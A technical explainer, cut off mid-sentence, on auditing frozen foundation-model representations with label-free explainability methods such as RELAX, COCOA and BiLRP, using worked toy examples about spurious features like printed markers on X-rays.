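# Auditing the representations of foundation models with explainability tools before downstream use

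## What a foundation model's representation is and why it is hard to inspect

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that its developers train once on broad data and many other people reuse for their own tasks. It often serves as an encoder, turning each input, such as an image or a passage of text, into a list of numbers called a representation. A smaller system then performs the task using only those numbers. Explainability tools, which are methods for finding out what a model's output depends on, can be applied to the representation itself before anyone builds on it. This is useful because if the numbers for a chest X-ray mostly reflect the lettering printed on the film, a diagnostic system that uses them may rely on the lettering too.

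Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* for models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many downstream tasks. A downstream task is one specific use, such as diagnosing a disease or sorting galaxies by shape. Their examples were BERT and GPT-3, which process text, and CLIP, which processes both images and text. They chose the word "foundation" partly because such a model is unfinished and needs adaptation before it does any particular job.

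An encoder is a function $f$ that maps an input $x$ to a vector $h = f(x)$ of $d$ numbers. For ResNet-50, a widely used image network, $d$ is 2,048. Many papers call the vector an embedding. Embeddings are useful because inputs that are alike in the ways training captured have vectors that are close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

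Building on an encoder takes the least computing when its parameters are left unchanged, or "frozen". For example, a hospital team might download an encoder, run a few hundred labelled scans through it, store the resulting vectors and fit a linear classifier to them. The classifier has one weight per coordinate for each class, and it predicts the class with the highest weighted sum. *Label-efficient underwater image classification with logistic regression on frozen foundation model embeddings* (2026) uses an 86-million-parameter version of the image encoder DINOv3, distilled from a much larger network that its developers trained on roughly 1.7 billion web images. *Morphology classification for galaxies in the Kilo Degree Survey* (2026) gives the usual reasons for freezing an encoder: it lowers the risk of overfitting a small labelled set, and it saves computing because only the classifier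 needs training.

Researchers use the same set-up to test representations. They train a linear probe, which is a linear classifier on frozen representations, and use its accuracy as a measure of how good the representations are. High accuracy shows that the vector holds the relevant information in an easily readable form, but not which parts of the image the information came from.

### Two kinds of pretraining

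Developers of an encoder seldom have labels for the tasks that later users will bring, so they train on a substitute task whose answers come free with the data. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, presented SimCLR, which trains an encoder to match two altered copies of the same image. From a batch of $N$ images it makes $2N$ views by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The encoder turns each view into a vector $h$, and a small extra network, the projection head, turns $h$ into $z$. For two views $i$ and $j$ of one image, the loss, the quantity that training lowers, is

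$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where sim is cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss is low when $z_i$ is much closer to its partner than to the other $2N-2$ views. After training the developers throw the projection head away and keep the encoder. Barlow Twins, from Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, also starts from two distorted views but does without the comparison to other images. It correlates every output coordinate for one view with every coordinate for the other and pushes the resulting table towards ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The ones make the two views agree, and the zeros stop the coordinates from duplicating each other.

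A network can match crops by using a shortcut. Chen and colleagues noticed that most crops of one photograph have a similar mix of colours, so a colour histogram alone is enough to tell which crops belong together. SimCLR therefore distorts the colours. Raising the distortion from an eighth of its standard strength to full strength increased a linear probe's accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, from 59.6% to 63.2%. Chen and colleagues also found that with only one type of alteration, the network could match pairs almost perfectly and still produce poor representations. Success at the pretraining task is therefore weak evidence about what the encoder has learned.

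To train CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. For a batch of $N$ pairs, training raises the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the $N$ true pairings and lowers it for the $N^2 - N$ false ones. With batches of 32,768, each image's embedding has to be closer to that of its own caption than to those of 32,767 others. Anything in the image that helps identify the caption is useful for this, including a brand name on the side of a truck. CLIP also learned to read text in images, although this was not an explicit training objective.

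*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) argues that cropping favours whatever is in the middle of a photograph, often a person, because that alone is enough to match the crops, and that caption matching favours lettering, faces and other identifying marks.

### What attribution needs

The most common explainability tool is attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to a chosen output. With an ordinary classifier, the output is easy to choose. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, describe an idealised model of prostate cancer risk with two outputs, the probability of death with treatment and the probability without it. A doctor can pick either one, or the difference between them, and ask how much each entry in the patient's record contributed. The simplest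 method takes the derivative of the chosen number with respect to each input value. More elaborate methods divide the number among the inputs, so that the scores add up to the number minus a constant baseline. All these methods start from a single number whose meaning the user knows.

A representation might have 2,048 numbers, none of them labelled. One could compute a heat map for each number on a single X-ray, but nobody could say what any of the maps represented. Picking one number to inspect would be arbitrary, and the missing labels are only part of the problem.

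### Rotating a representation

An encoder with only two output coordinates might map two images to the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Both vectors have length 1, so their cosine similarity is their dot product, 0.8. Rotating every vector the encoder produces by 45 degrees changes the first to about (0.71, 0.71) and the second to about (0.14, 0.99). Their dot product is 0.71 × 0.14 + 0.71 × 0.99, which is still 0.8.

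A linear classifier also works equally well after the rotation. With weights (1, 0), it gave the two images scores of 1 and 0.8. Rotating the weights along with the vectors, to (0.71, 0.71), leaves the scores unchanged. The same holds in any number of dimensions. If $Q$ is a rotation, so that $Q^\top Q = I$, then $(Qh)^\top(Qh') = h^\top h'$ for any two representations, and $(Qw)^\top(Qh) = w^\top h$ for any weights.

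Every individual coordinate has changed, though, and neither set of coordinates describes the images more correctly than the other. Before the rotation, both images scored high on the first coordinate, and the first image scored zero on the second. Afterwards, the first image scores equally on both coordinates, and the second image scores almost zero on the first.

Training often does not determine which rotation or reflection of a representation a model learns. Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Embedding Models Meet* that the losses behind most embedding models depend only on distances or dot products, which stay the same when all the vectors are rotated or reflected together. In one experiment, they retrained a film recommender on successive months of ratings. Vectors from one version were useless for finding similar films in another until a rotation aligned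 the two. If someone had labelled coordinate 17 as representing westerns, that label would no longer have been valid after the next retraining.

The same thing happens between models from different developers. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (Gupta, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's CLIP with three separately trained models of the same general type. On pictures of pets, two models' vectors for the same image had a cosine similarity near zero, which rose to between about 0.8 and 0.9 after a single orthogonal map (a rotation, possibly with a reflection). The similarities between images were therefore largely the same in both models, although the coordinates were different. Some training objectives allow representations to differ even more. According to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), cross-entropy objectives, the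 standard kind for language models, determine a representation only up to an invertible linear map, which can stretch and shear as well as rotate.

Individual axes sometimes do carry meaning. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) examined the 256 units of a late layer in AlexNet, an early image classifier, after training it to recognise scenes. It counted how many distinct visual concepts lined up with a single unit, then applied a random rotation to the layer and counted again. The number fell by 80%, although the rotated layer could tell images apart just as well. The original axes were special in that network, perhaps because its nonlinear steps act on one coordinate at a time. CLIP's encoders, however, end in a learned linear map, which can absorb a rotation without affecting performance. Whether an encoder's axes carry meaning therefore has to be measured for that encoder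 and can't be inferred from its accuracy.

### Shared dimensions, missing tasks and closed data

An axis that has a meaning may have more than one. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a neuron that responds strongly to both donuts and carrots. One explanation is that a network has more features to store than dimensions to store them in. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) trained very small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the networks stored only the two most important. When each feature was rare, they stored more than two, along directions that were not perpendicular, so the features interfered somewhat. This interference was tolerable because rare features seldom occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore names rare features as the natural candidates for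 sharing dimensions, and a stamp that one hospital prints on its scans would be such a feature.

This mixing limits what an auditor can learn by inspecting coordinates one at a time. *SAE-Audit* (2026) studied clinical-trial representations and found that single neurons identified only 5 expert-annotated attributes to a moderate standard, compared with 58 for the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the vector in terms of a large learned dictionary. The representations therefore contained the information, but mostly not in individual coordinates.

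Suppose an auditor overcomes these difficulties and finds that an encoder responds strongly to people in the background of photographs. This is a flaw if the encoder will be used to classify fish species, because an angler's presence is little help in identifying the fish, but it is useful for counting visitors to a park. Kauffmann and colleagues likewise note that such features may help with many downstream tasks. With an ordinary classifier, the label provides a standard for judging which features are legitimate. A representation that nobody has yet used for a task has no such standard, so an explanation can show that it depends on a feature but not whether that dependence is a flaw.

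The training data would help auditors, who could count how often lettering or people appear with a given kind of image, but these data are often unavailable. OpenAI released CLIP's weights but not its 400 million image-text pairs. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), most replications use open collections such as LAION, whose larger collection has 5.85 billion pairs. A replica's data are only a rough guide to the original's.

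### The Clever Hans effect

Clever Hans was a horse that could supposedly do arithmetic, giving correct answers by scuffing a hoof. According to heise online's *Smart Hans effect*, he could tell from his trainer when to stop, and the results did not hold up without the trainer.

In machine learning, the Clever Hans effect occurs when a model gets the right answers by relying on irrelevant features, so it fails when those features change. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a statement from the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, gives the example of a classifier that recognises pictures of horses mainly by a watermark. The watermark is a spurious feature, meaning one that correlates with the right answer in the data but is not evidence for it.

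Ordinary testing misses the effect because the test data usually come from the same source as the training data. Suppose a printed marker appears on 95% of the scans of sick patients in a collection and on 5% of the scans of healthy patients. A classifier that uses only the marker is right 95% of the time. It will also score about 95% on scans held back for testing, since the marker appears on these in the same proportions, and cross-validation only repeats the same test on other parts of the collection. At a hospital that prints no markers, the classifier would call every patient healthy.

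A flaw in an ordinary classifier spoils one task, but when the effect sits in a frozen encoder, it can reach every system built on that encoder, because they all receive the same vectors. Bommasani and colleagues warned of such "single points of failure" and of defects that all adapted models inherit. The spurious feature may be so prominent in the vector that a classifier trained on few labelled examples relies on it. The encoder may also have discarded features that the task needs, and careful labelling cannot restore them unless the encoder is retrained. Further training does not always remove the flaw. According to BIFOLD, PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP specialised for medicine, inherited CLIP's reliance on text. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) extends the concern to whole fields. If most products in a field rest on one or a few foundation models, a quirk in those models could cause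 the same failures in all of the products at once.

A downstream classifier does not always inherit a problem from the representation. A vector can contain a trace of the printed marker without harm if the classifier gives that trace no weight, as it might when markers are equally common among the sick and the healthy in its training set. But the classifier's developers can arrange for that only if they know about the marker. An audit is meant to give them that knowledge by checking what the representation depends on. It takes place before a downstream task is chosen, or at the latest before a system that uses the representation goes into service. There may be no labels or error rate at that stage, so the auditor has to work from the encoder and a set of inputs.

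## Tracing a representation back to the input without labels

An attribution method explains a single number, but an encoder outputs a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Researchers therefore compute one number from the whole vector, usually its similarity to some reference vector, and then run an ordinary attribution method on that number. *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) calls the rule that produces the number an explanation target function. Like a classifier that outputs the probability of a disease, this function takes an input and returns one number, so existing attribution software works on it unchanged.

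The simplest number to trace back to the input is the average of the representation's coordinates, which Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2023) used as a baseline for their method in *RELAX*. However, this average depends on the rotation a model happened to learn. If two images have the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), their averages are 0.5 and 0.7. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees changes the averages to about 0.71 and 0.57, which reverses their order. Dot products and cosines stay the same under rotation, and the three main methods all use one or the other.

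Two families of attribution method can then trace the number back to the input. Gradient-based methods use the derivatives of the number with respect to the input. Integrated Gradients, for example, averages each pixel's derivative along a straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the real one, then multiplies that average by the pixel's total change. Removal-based methods hide parts of the input and record how the number changes. They need many runs of the encoder but no access to its internals.

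### Comparing an input with itself

Crabbé and van der Schaar proposed label-free feature importance, which explains the inner product between the representation of the original input $x$ and that of an altered input $\tilde{x}$:

$$g_x(\tilde{x}) = \langle f(x), f(\tilde{x}) \rangle = \sum_{j=1}^{d} f_j(x)\, f_j(\tilde{x})$$

The vector $f(x)$ stays fixed while the attribution method varies $\tilde{x}$. If $a_i(g, x)$ is the score an ordinary method gives input feature $i$ for the output $g$, the label-free score is $b_i = a_i(g_x, x)$.

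Attributing $g_x$ takes less computation than attributing each of the $d$ coordinates separately. The separate approach would compute a heat map for each coordinate, weight each map by the value of its coordinate, and sum the results, so that inactive coordinates add nothing. Many attribution methods are linear, meaning that their scores for a sum of outputs are the sums of the separate scores. With a linear method, attributing $g_x$ once gives the same result as the weighted sum. For ResNet-50, this requires one heat map instead of 2,048.

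The scores also have a known total if the attribution method is one whose scores add up to the output minus a baseline. Setting the altered input equal to the original gives

$$\sum_i b_i = g_x(x) - b_0 = \langle f(x), f(x) \rangle - b_0 = \|f(x)\|^2 - b_0$$

With Integrated Gradients, $b_0$ is $\langle f(x), f(\bar{x}) \rangle$, where $\bar{x}$ is the baseline input. The scores therefore add up to the squared length of $f(x)$ minus $b_0$.

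A toy encoder makes this concrete. Suppose it receives two inputs, fish and person, each equal to 1 if present in a photograph and 0 if absent, and outputs

$$f = (\text{fish},\; 3 \times \text{person})$$

For a photograph of an angler holding a catch, both inputs are 1 and the representation is (1, 3). Its inner product with the representation of an altered input is $1 \times \text{fish} + 3 \times (3 \times \text{person})$, or fish + 9 × person. With a baseline where both inputs are 0, the label-free scores are 1 for fish and 9 for person, which sum to $1^2 + 3^2 = 10$.

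The encoder multiplies person by 3, but the score is 9 because both the fixed vector and the altered one contain that factor. Label-free maps therefore exaggerate whatever is large in the representation. They also do not predict what a later classifier will use. For example, a linear classifier with weights (1, 0) would use the fish and ignore the person. The score of 9 does show that the person dominates distances between vectors, which matters for nearest-neighbour search and for classifiers fitted to few examples.

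Crabbé and van der Schaar checked the scores on three encoders, one each for handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and small photographs. They replaced the highest-scoring features with baseline values and measured how far the representation moved. It moved sharply for the first few features and more slowly after that. It also moved much further than when they replaced features at random. Integrated Gradients gave the best ranking for all three encoders.

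### Hiding parts of the image at random

RELAX uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the vectors. An image's similarity to itself is 1, the maximum, so every derivative at that point is zero and a plain gradient map would be blank. Wickstrøm and colleagues hide parts of the image instead. They multiply the image $X$ by a random mask $M$ whose values lie between 0 (hidden) and 1 (visible), encode the result as $\bar{h}$, and compare it with the original representation $h$. The importance of pixel $(i,j)$ is

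$$R_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_M\left[s(h, \bar{h})\, M_{ij}\right] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} s(h, \bar{h}_n)\, M_{ij}(n)$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity and $N$ is the number of masks. A pixel scores high if the representation tends to stay close to the original whenever that pixel is visible.

In the toy example, hiding each input with probability one half produces four equally likely masks. The similarity is 1 with both inputs visible, about 0.95 with only the person visible and about 0.32 with only the fish visible. With both hidden, the vector is all zeros and has no direction, so the similarity can count as 0. The person's score is (1 + 0.95)/4, or 0.49, and the fish's is (1 + 0.32)/4, or 0.33. The person still scores higher than the fish, but the ratio between their scores is about 1.5 instead of the earlier 9.

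If the photograph also contains sky that has no effect on the encoder's output, the sky still scores about 0.28, nearly as high as the fish. It is visible half the time, regardless of what else is visible, so its score is half the average similarity. Only the differences between pixels in the same map are informative, and the usual red-to-blue colouring can make small differences look large.

The masks also limit the detail. Wickstrøm and colleagues draw a 7 × 7 grid of random zeros and ones, enlarge it smoothly to the size of the image, 224 × 224 pixels, and shift it at random. Each cell covers about 32 × 32 pixels, so a small printed letter on an X-ray would show up as a broad patch at best. But the method needs only inputs and outputs, so it works on any function that turns an image into a vector. They applied it to an older, hand-designed set of image features based on edges. In a photograph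 of a cat on a staircase, much of the emphasis for these features fell on a cord running along the stairs, while for two neural encoders it fell mainly on the cat.

One test compared RELAX with gradient maps by checking whether the highest-scoring pixel fell on an object that annotators had outlined. On PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, this happened for 85.2% of images with RELAX and 75.9% with averaged gradients, using a SimCLR encoder. In a small user study, 13 people picked their preferred map for each of 10 images, and 108 of the 130 votes went to RELAX or a filtered version of it. These results are of little help to an auditor because both tests favor maps that highlight what people consider important. An accurate map of an encoder that relied on the background would do badly on them.

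### How many masks are enough

Averaging over random masks introduces sampling error. Wickstrøm and colleagues proved that the error at a given pixel stays below $t$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if

$$N \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}$$

An error below 0.01 with 99% confidence requires about 26,500 masks, since $\ln(200)$ is about 5.30 and is divided by 0.0002. The 3,000 masks used in the *RELAX* experiments guarantee an error below about 0.03 at the same confidence. Yet the *RELAX* preprint (Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues, 2021) states that 3,000 masks ensure an error below 0.01 with probability 0.99, and the journal version repeats this.

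An error of 0.03 would be serious because the scores within an image can differ by less than that. *REPEAT* (Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same first author, shows the scores for one photograph, nearly all of which lie between about 0.79 and 0.81. In practice, similarities vary far less than the proof allows for, so the sampling error is much smaller than the bound, as measurements in an appendix to the RELAX paper confirm. The 3,000 masks may well be enough, although the theorem does not show this. An auditor can check by running the method twice with fresh masks and comparing the maps.

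The bound also assumes that similarities lie between 0 and 1, which holds for ResNet-50 because its outputs are never negative. A vision transformer's outputs can be negative, so the cosine can fall to −1, and the same guarantee then requires four times as many masks. The preprint of *REPEAT* (2024) proposes a tighter bound based on the similarities observed in practice, which ranged from 0.5 to 0.84. It gives 1,258 masks for an error of 0.035 at 95% confidence, but its formula yields about 510 for those numbers. The lower figure would not be safe, because the average is over similarity times mask value, and that product drops to 0, below the observed range, whenever the mask hides the pixel.

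### What the uncertainty map measures

RELAX comes with a second map, which reports an uncertainty for each pixel:

$$U_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left(s(h, \bar{h}_n) - \bar{R}_{ij}\right)^2 M_{ij}(n)$$

Here $\bar{R}_{ij}$ is the estimated importance. The formula measures how widely the similarity varies among the masks that leave the pixel visible. This variation can be large even when the pixel is clearly important. *REPEAT* gives the example of two pixels that both score 5.6 when anything above 2 counts as important. One score varies by 0.1 and the other by 1.2. The second pixel would be uncertain under RELAX, even though its score stays well above 2.

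REPEAT runs RELAX ten times, with new masks each time. In each run, it marks the pixels that score above the image's average, and it uses these marks to estimate the probability $p$ that a pixel is important. The uncertainty is $p(1-p)$, which is highest for pixels marked in about half the runs.

REPEAT and RELAX differed in a sanity check that compares a trained encoder's uncertainty map with that of the same network after its parameters are replaced with random numbers. The random network should give the more scattered map, which would produce a positive score. With ResNet-50 on PASCAL VOC, REPEAT scored 0.48 and RELAX scored −0.08. The preprint also tested whether uncertainty could separate satellite images from everyday photographs, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With ResNet-50, REPEAT scored 1.000 and RELAX scored 0.000, because RELAX assigned lower uncertainty to the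 unfamiliar satellite images. But REPEAT was not reliable in every setting. With a vision transformer and small pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar images, it scored 0.001, perhaps because it rated the plain black backgrounds as unimportant with low uncertainty.

Wickstrøm and colleagues also offer a version of RELAX that deletes high-uncertainty pixels from the map. In one of their examples, this filter removed a second bird in the background, so an auditor looking for unexpected influences has reason to look at the unfiltered map first.

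### Choosing a corpus and a foil

Comparing an image with itself shows what its representation depends on overall. Often an auditor has a narrower question, such as which parts of an X-ray make it resemble the abnormal cases. COCOA, the method of Lin and colleagues, uses two sets of reference inputs. The corpus $C$ contains the examples of interest, and the foil $F$ contains examples to contrast them with. The number to explain is

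$$\gamma(x) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} s(x, c) \;-\; \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{v \in F} s(x, v)$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity of two representations. Geometrically, this measures how far the vector for $x$ points along the line from the average foil direction towards the average corpus direction.

This example uses dot products instead of cosines to simplify the arithmetic. The corpus is one picture of a fish alone, with vector (1, 0), and the foil is one picture of a person alone, with vector (0, 3). For the toy encoder, the number to explain is fish − 9 × person, so the fish scores +1 and the person scores −9. The person was the largest positive contributor in the label-free map and is now strongly negative. Both maps are correct, because the person accounts for most of the vector and also makes the photograph look less like a picture of a fish and more like a picture of a person. With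 cosines, as in the published method, the signs are the same but the sizes differ. The full photograph scores −0.63, removing the person raises this to 1, and removing the fish lowers it to −1.

The choice of foil can hide a flaw, because anything that the corpus and foil share equally cancels out. Suppose the corpus shows anglers with fish, at (1, 3), and the foil shows anglers without fish, at (0, 3). The dot-product version becomes (fish + 9 × person) − 9 × person, which equals fish. The person component scores zero, although it accounts for nine tenths of the vector's squared length. An auditor who suspects that an encoder relies on people therefore needs a foil without them.

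For models such as CLIP, a caption can serve as the corpus. Lin and colleagues used sentences of the form "This is a photo of a" followed by a noun, with other nouns as the foil. In a picture with both a bicycle and a car, they could highlight either one by naming it in the caption. For most of the same pictures, label-free maps spread over several objects and were hard to interpret. COCOA's developers acknowledge that it cannot explain similarity to a corpus about which the encoder has learned nothing, and that it gives no warning when this happens.

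*HiLRP* (2026) passes a score backwards through a vision transformer layer by layer while preserving its total. The score can be the cosine similarity between the representations of an image and its mirror image, which serves as the reference. The resulting map shows which pixels keep the two representations alike, a similarity that contrastive pretraining encourages. Because cosine similarity does not change when a vector is scaled, the pixel scores would add up to zero, so HiLRP treats the denominator of the cosine as a constant.

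### Insertion and deletion tests

Lin and colleagues evaluated COCOA with insertion and deletion, two common tests for heat maps. Deletion starts with the complete image and replaces its pixels with those of a blurred version, in order from highest score to lowest. After each step, the tester records a measure, such as the probability that a classifier gives to the correct class. If the ranking is good, the measure drops early and the area under its curve is small. Insertion starts with the blurred image and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a large area is better.

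Lin and colleagues used three encoders: SimCLR trained on ImageNet, a related self-supervised network trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and a network trained with labels on MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays. Each corpus held 100 images of one class, and each foil held 1,500 random training images. They tested 250 images from each photograph collection and 50 X-rays. One measure was the COCOA number, on which COCOA always did best, as they concede is unsurprising. Their more informative measure was the probability that a classifier taking the representation as input assigned to the corpus class.

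The table gives results for images from the corpus class. RELAX adapts RISE, a masking method for classifiers, so label-free attribution with RISE is the same method as RELAX.

| Attribution method and number explained | ImageNet insertion | ImageNet deletion | CIFAR-10 insertion | CIFAR-10 deletion | MURA insertion | MURA deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, label-free | 0.362 | 0.136 | 0.403 | 0.249 | 0.631 | 0.513 |
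| Integrated Gradients, COCOA | 0.422 | 0.119 | 0.386 | 0.230 | 0.807 | 0.330 |
| RISE, label-free (RELAX) | 0.396 | 0.160 | 0.630 | 0.283 | 0.704 | 0.600 |
| RISE, COCOA | 0.456 | 0.126 | 0.663 | 0.256 | 0.840 | 0.415 |
| Random ranking | 0.269 | 0.268 | 0.329 | 0.329 | 0.624 | 0.629 |

COCOA's advantage is largest on the X-rays, where label-free Integrated Gradients hardly beat a random ranking on insertion. On CIFAR-10 with Integrated Gradients, however, label-free attribution did better on insertion (0.403 against 0.386), while COCOA did better on deletion. The confidence intervals for the two insertion scores overlap slightly, so the methods may be nearly tied on insertion. On that dataset, the choice of attribution method mattered much more than the choice of which number to explain. Switching label-free attribution from Integrated Gradients to RISE raised insertion from 0.403 to 0.630,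 although it made deletion somewhat worse.

Lin and colleagues also tested images from outside the corpus class, to find which pixels make a picture of a dog, for example, resemble cats. On the X-rays, COCOA with RISE scored 0.590 on insertion, against 0.330 for RELAX and 0.406 for a random ranking. RELAX does worse than chance because it ranks highest the pixels that keep an image looking like itself. On ImageNet, COCOA also scored well above the label-free maps, but the probabilities were tiny. Its insertion score with Integrated Gradients was 0.0017, so even the best-ranked pixels barely raised the classifier's probability for the corpus class.

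Developers of heat maps for classifiers still compare their methods by these scores, as *Learn to Rank* (2026) does. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises the areas under the two curves directly. A good score is weaker evidence that a map is right when the method was designed to do well on that test.

### Naming training examples

An explanation can point to training examples instead of pixels. If the training X-rays most closely tied to a new scan all carry the same printed marker, an auditor has a lead that a heat map might not provide. Crabbé and van der Schaar describe two ways to find such examples without labels.

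Loss-based methods estimate how much the loss on an input $x$ would rise if the developers removed the training example $x^n$ and retrained the model. Retraining for every example would take far too long, so influence functions approximate the change from derivatives:

$$\text{change in loss} \approx \frac{1}{N}\, \nabla L(x)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x^n)$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $\nabla L$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The label-free version uses the pretraining loss and takes derivatives only with respect to the encoder's parameters, since other parts of the model may not be used later. An autoencoder, for example, is trained to compress an input and then reconstruct it, but only the half that compresses is used afterwards. The approach does not obviously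 extend to SimCLR and similar models, because their loss depends on several images at once.

Representation-based methods need only the vectors. They either find the training examples nearest to $f(x)$ or find the weighted average of training vectors that best approximates it and use the weights as scores. These methods also work for contrastive encoders. But the scores measure resemblance, so a high score does not show that removing the example would have changed the encoder. Both approaches require the training data, so outsiders auditing CLIP cannot use them.

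Crabbé and van der Schaar checked the scores against class labels that the encoders had never seen. The highest-scoring training examples shared the test image's label far more often than the lowest-scoring ones, and representation-based methods usually did better than loss-based methods.

They then used both kinds of explanation to compare four encoders of handwritten digits. One had learned to reconstruct images, one to remove noise and one to fill in missing parts, and the fourth came from a classifier. The average correlation between two encoders ranged from 0.31 to 0.44 for their heat maps and from 0.06 to 0.12 for their example scores. Auditing one encoder is therefore a poor substitute for auditing another, even when both learned from the same images.

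### Heat maps of individual coordinates

Label-free importance merges all the coordinates into one map, which would lose information if each coordinate had a clear meaning of its own. Some autoencoders are trained with a penalty that encourages each coordinate to follow a single property of the image, such as the position or size of a shape. This goal is known as disentanglement, and a setting called $\beta$ controls the strength of the penalty.

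Crabbé and van der Schaar trained 120 of these autoencoders on handwritten digits and another 120 on dSprites, a set of simple computer-generated shapes. They made a heat map for each coordinate and measured how strongly each model's maps correlated with one another. If disentanglement made the coordinates depend on different parts of the image, this correlation should fall as $\beta$ rises. On the digits it fell only slightly, with a rank correlation of −0.15 between $\beta$ and the similarity of the maps. On the shapes the maps became more alike, with a rank correlation of +0.43.

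This happens because different properties can depend on the same pixels. A shape's edges reveal both its position and its size, so the maps for a position coordinate and a size coordinate will both highlight the edges. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that merging the maps loses little, at least for these models. The result also shows a limit of every method in this section. A heat map indicates where in the image the information comes from, but not what information the encoder extracts. A bright patch over the lettering on an X-ray could mean that the encoder has identified the letters, or only that it has detected something white in the corner.

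*CEIR* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2023) attributes a representation to named concepts instead of pixels. It scores each image on a list of concepts written by a language model, compresses those scores into a representation, and then applies label-free importance to the concepts. The explanations are in words, but they apply to a representation built for the purpose, not to an encoder that someone else has already released.

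Another approach is to explain a more specific number, the activation of a single learned feature. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) do this for CLIP in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, attributing a feature's activation to patches of the image. The patches where a feature was most active were often not the ones that caused it to activate. One feature that seemed to respond to open mouths also depended on eyes and a nose, and they describe it as a detector of roaring faces.

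## Explaining why a model represents two inputs as similar

Similarity between two inputs comes from pairs of features, one from each input. Suppose an encoder places two photographs of anglers close together. It might do so because both show a fish, because both show a person, or because it responds to the fish in one photograph much as it responds to the person in the other. The heat maps in the previous section can show that the fish matters, but not which part of the other photograph it matched.

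Two encoders can give identical heat maps while matching different things. In the earlier toy example with fish and person inputs, suppose encoder A outputs one number, fish + person, and encoder B outputs two, √2 × fish and √2 × person. For two photographs that each show a person with a fish, both encoders give a dot product of 4, and a heat map on either photograph scores the fish 2 and the person 2. But encoder A does not distinguish a fish from a person, so it gives a photograph of a fish alone and a photograph of a person alone a dot product of 1, while encoder B gives them 0. Dividing the score among pairs of inputs, one from each photograph, shows this difference: encoder A's 4 consists of 1 for each of the four possible pairs, including fish–person, and encoder B's consists of 2 for fish–fish and 2 for person–person.

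Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, write out this division for any linear encoder $f(x) = Wx$:

$$\langle Wx, Wx' \rangle = \sum_{i,i'} \langle W_i, W_{i'} \rangle\, x_i\, x'_{i'}$$

Here $W_i$ is the column of weights for input feature $i$. Every term contains one feature of $x$ and one of $x'$. Deep networks are not linear, so finding their terms requires a different method. Eberle and colleagues built one on an existing technique for explaining classifiers.

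### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains one output number by passing it backwards through the network. The software runs the network forwards and records the activation of every neuron. It then takes the value of the chosen output as that output's relevance and divides it among the neurons in the layer below, in proportion to how much each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the input. If neuron $j$ has activation $a_j$ and a connection of weight $w_{jk}$ to neuron $k$ above it, its relevance is

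$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\, R_k$$

For example, suppose a neuron has relevance 4 and received 2 from one neuron and 6 from another. It passes 1 back to the first and 3 back to the second, so the total stays at 4.

When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the denominator is small and the scores become large and erratic. A common remedy is to increase the positive weights by replacing $w$ with $w + \gamma \max(w, 0)$, where $\gamma$ is a small constant. Transformers need further changes because their attention layers multiply activations by one another, which breaks the conservation of relevance. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (Vasileiou and Eberle, 2024) restores most of this conservation by treating the attention weights and the denominators of normalisation layers as constants during the backward pass.

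### One pass for every coordinate

BiLRP, the method of Eberle and colleagues, runs LRP separately for each of the $d$ coordinates of the representation, once on each input. It then multiplies the two maps for each coordinate and adds up the products:

$$\mathrm{BiLRP}(x, x') = \sum_{m=1}^{d} \mathrm{LRP}(f_m, x) \otimes \mathrm{LRP}(f_m, x')$$

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every score in one map by every score in the other. The result is a table with a row for each feature of $x$ and a column for each feature of $x'$.

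The toy encoder of the previous section outputs (fish, 3 × person), so two copies of the angler photograph both have the vector (1, 3) and a dot product of 10. The fish coordinate has the map fish 1, person 0 on each copy, which contributes 1 × 1 = 1 to the pair fish–fish. The person coordinate has the map fish 0, person 3, which contributes 3 × 3 = 9 to person–person. The sum is:

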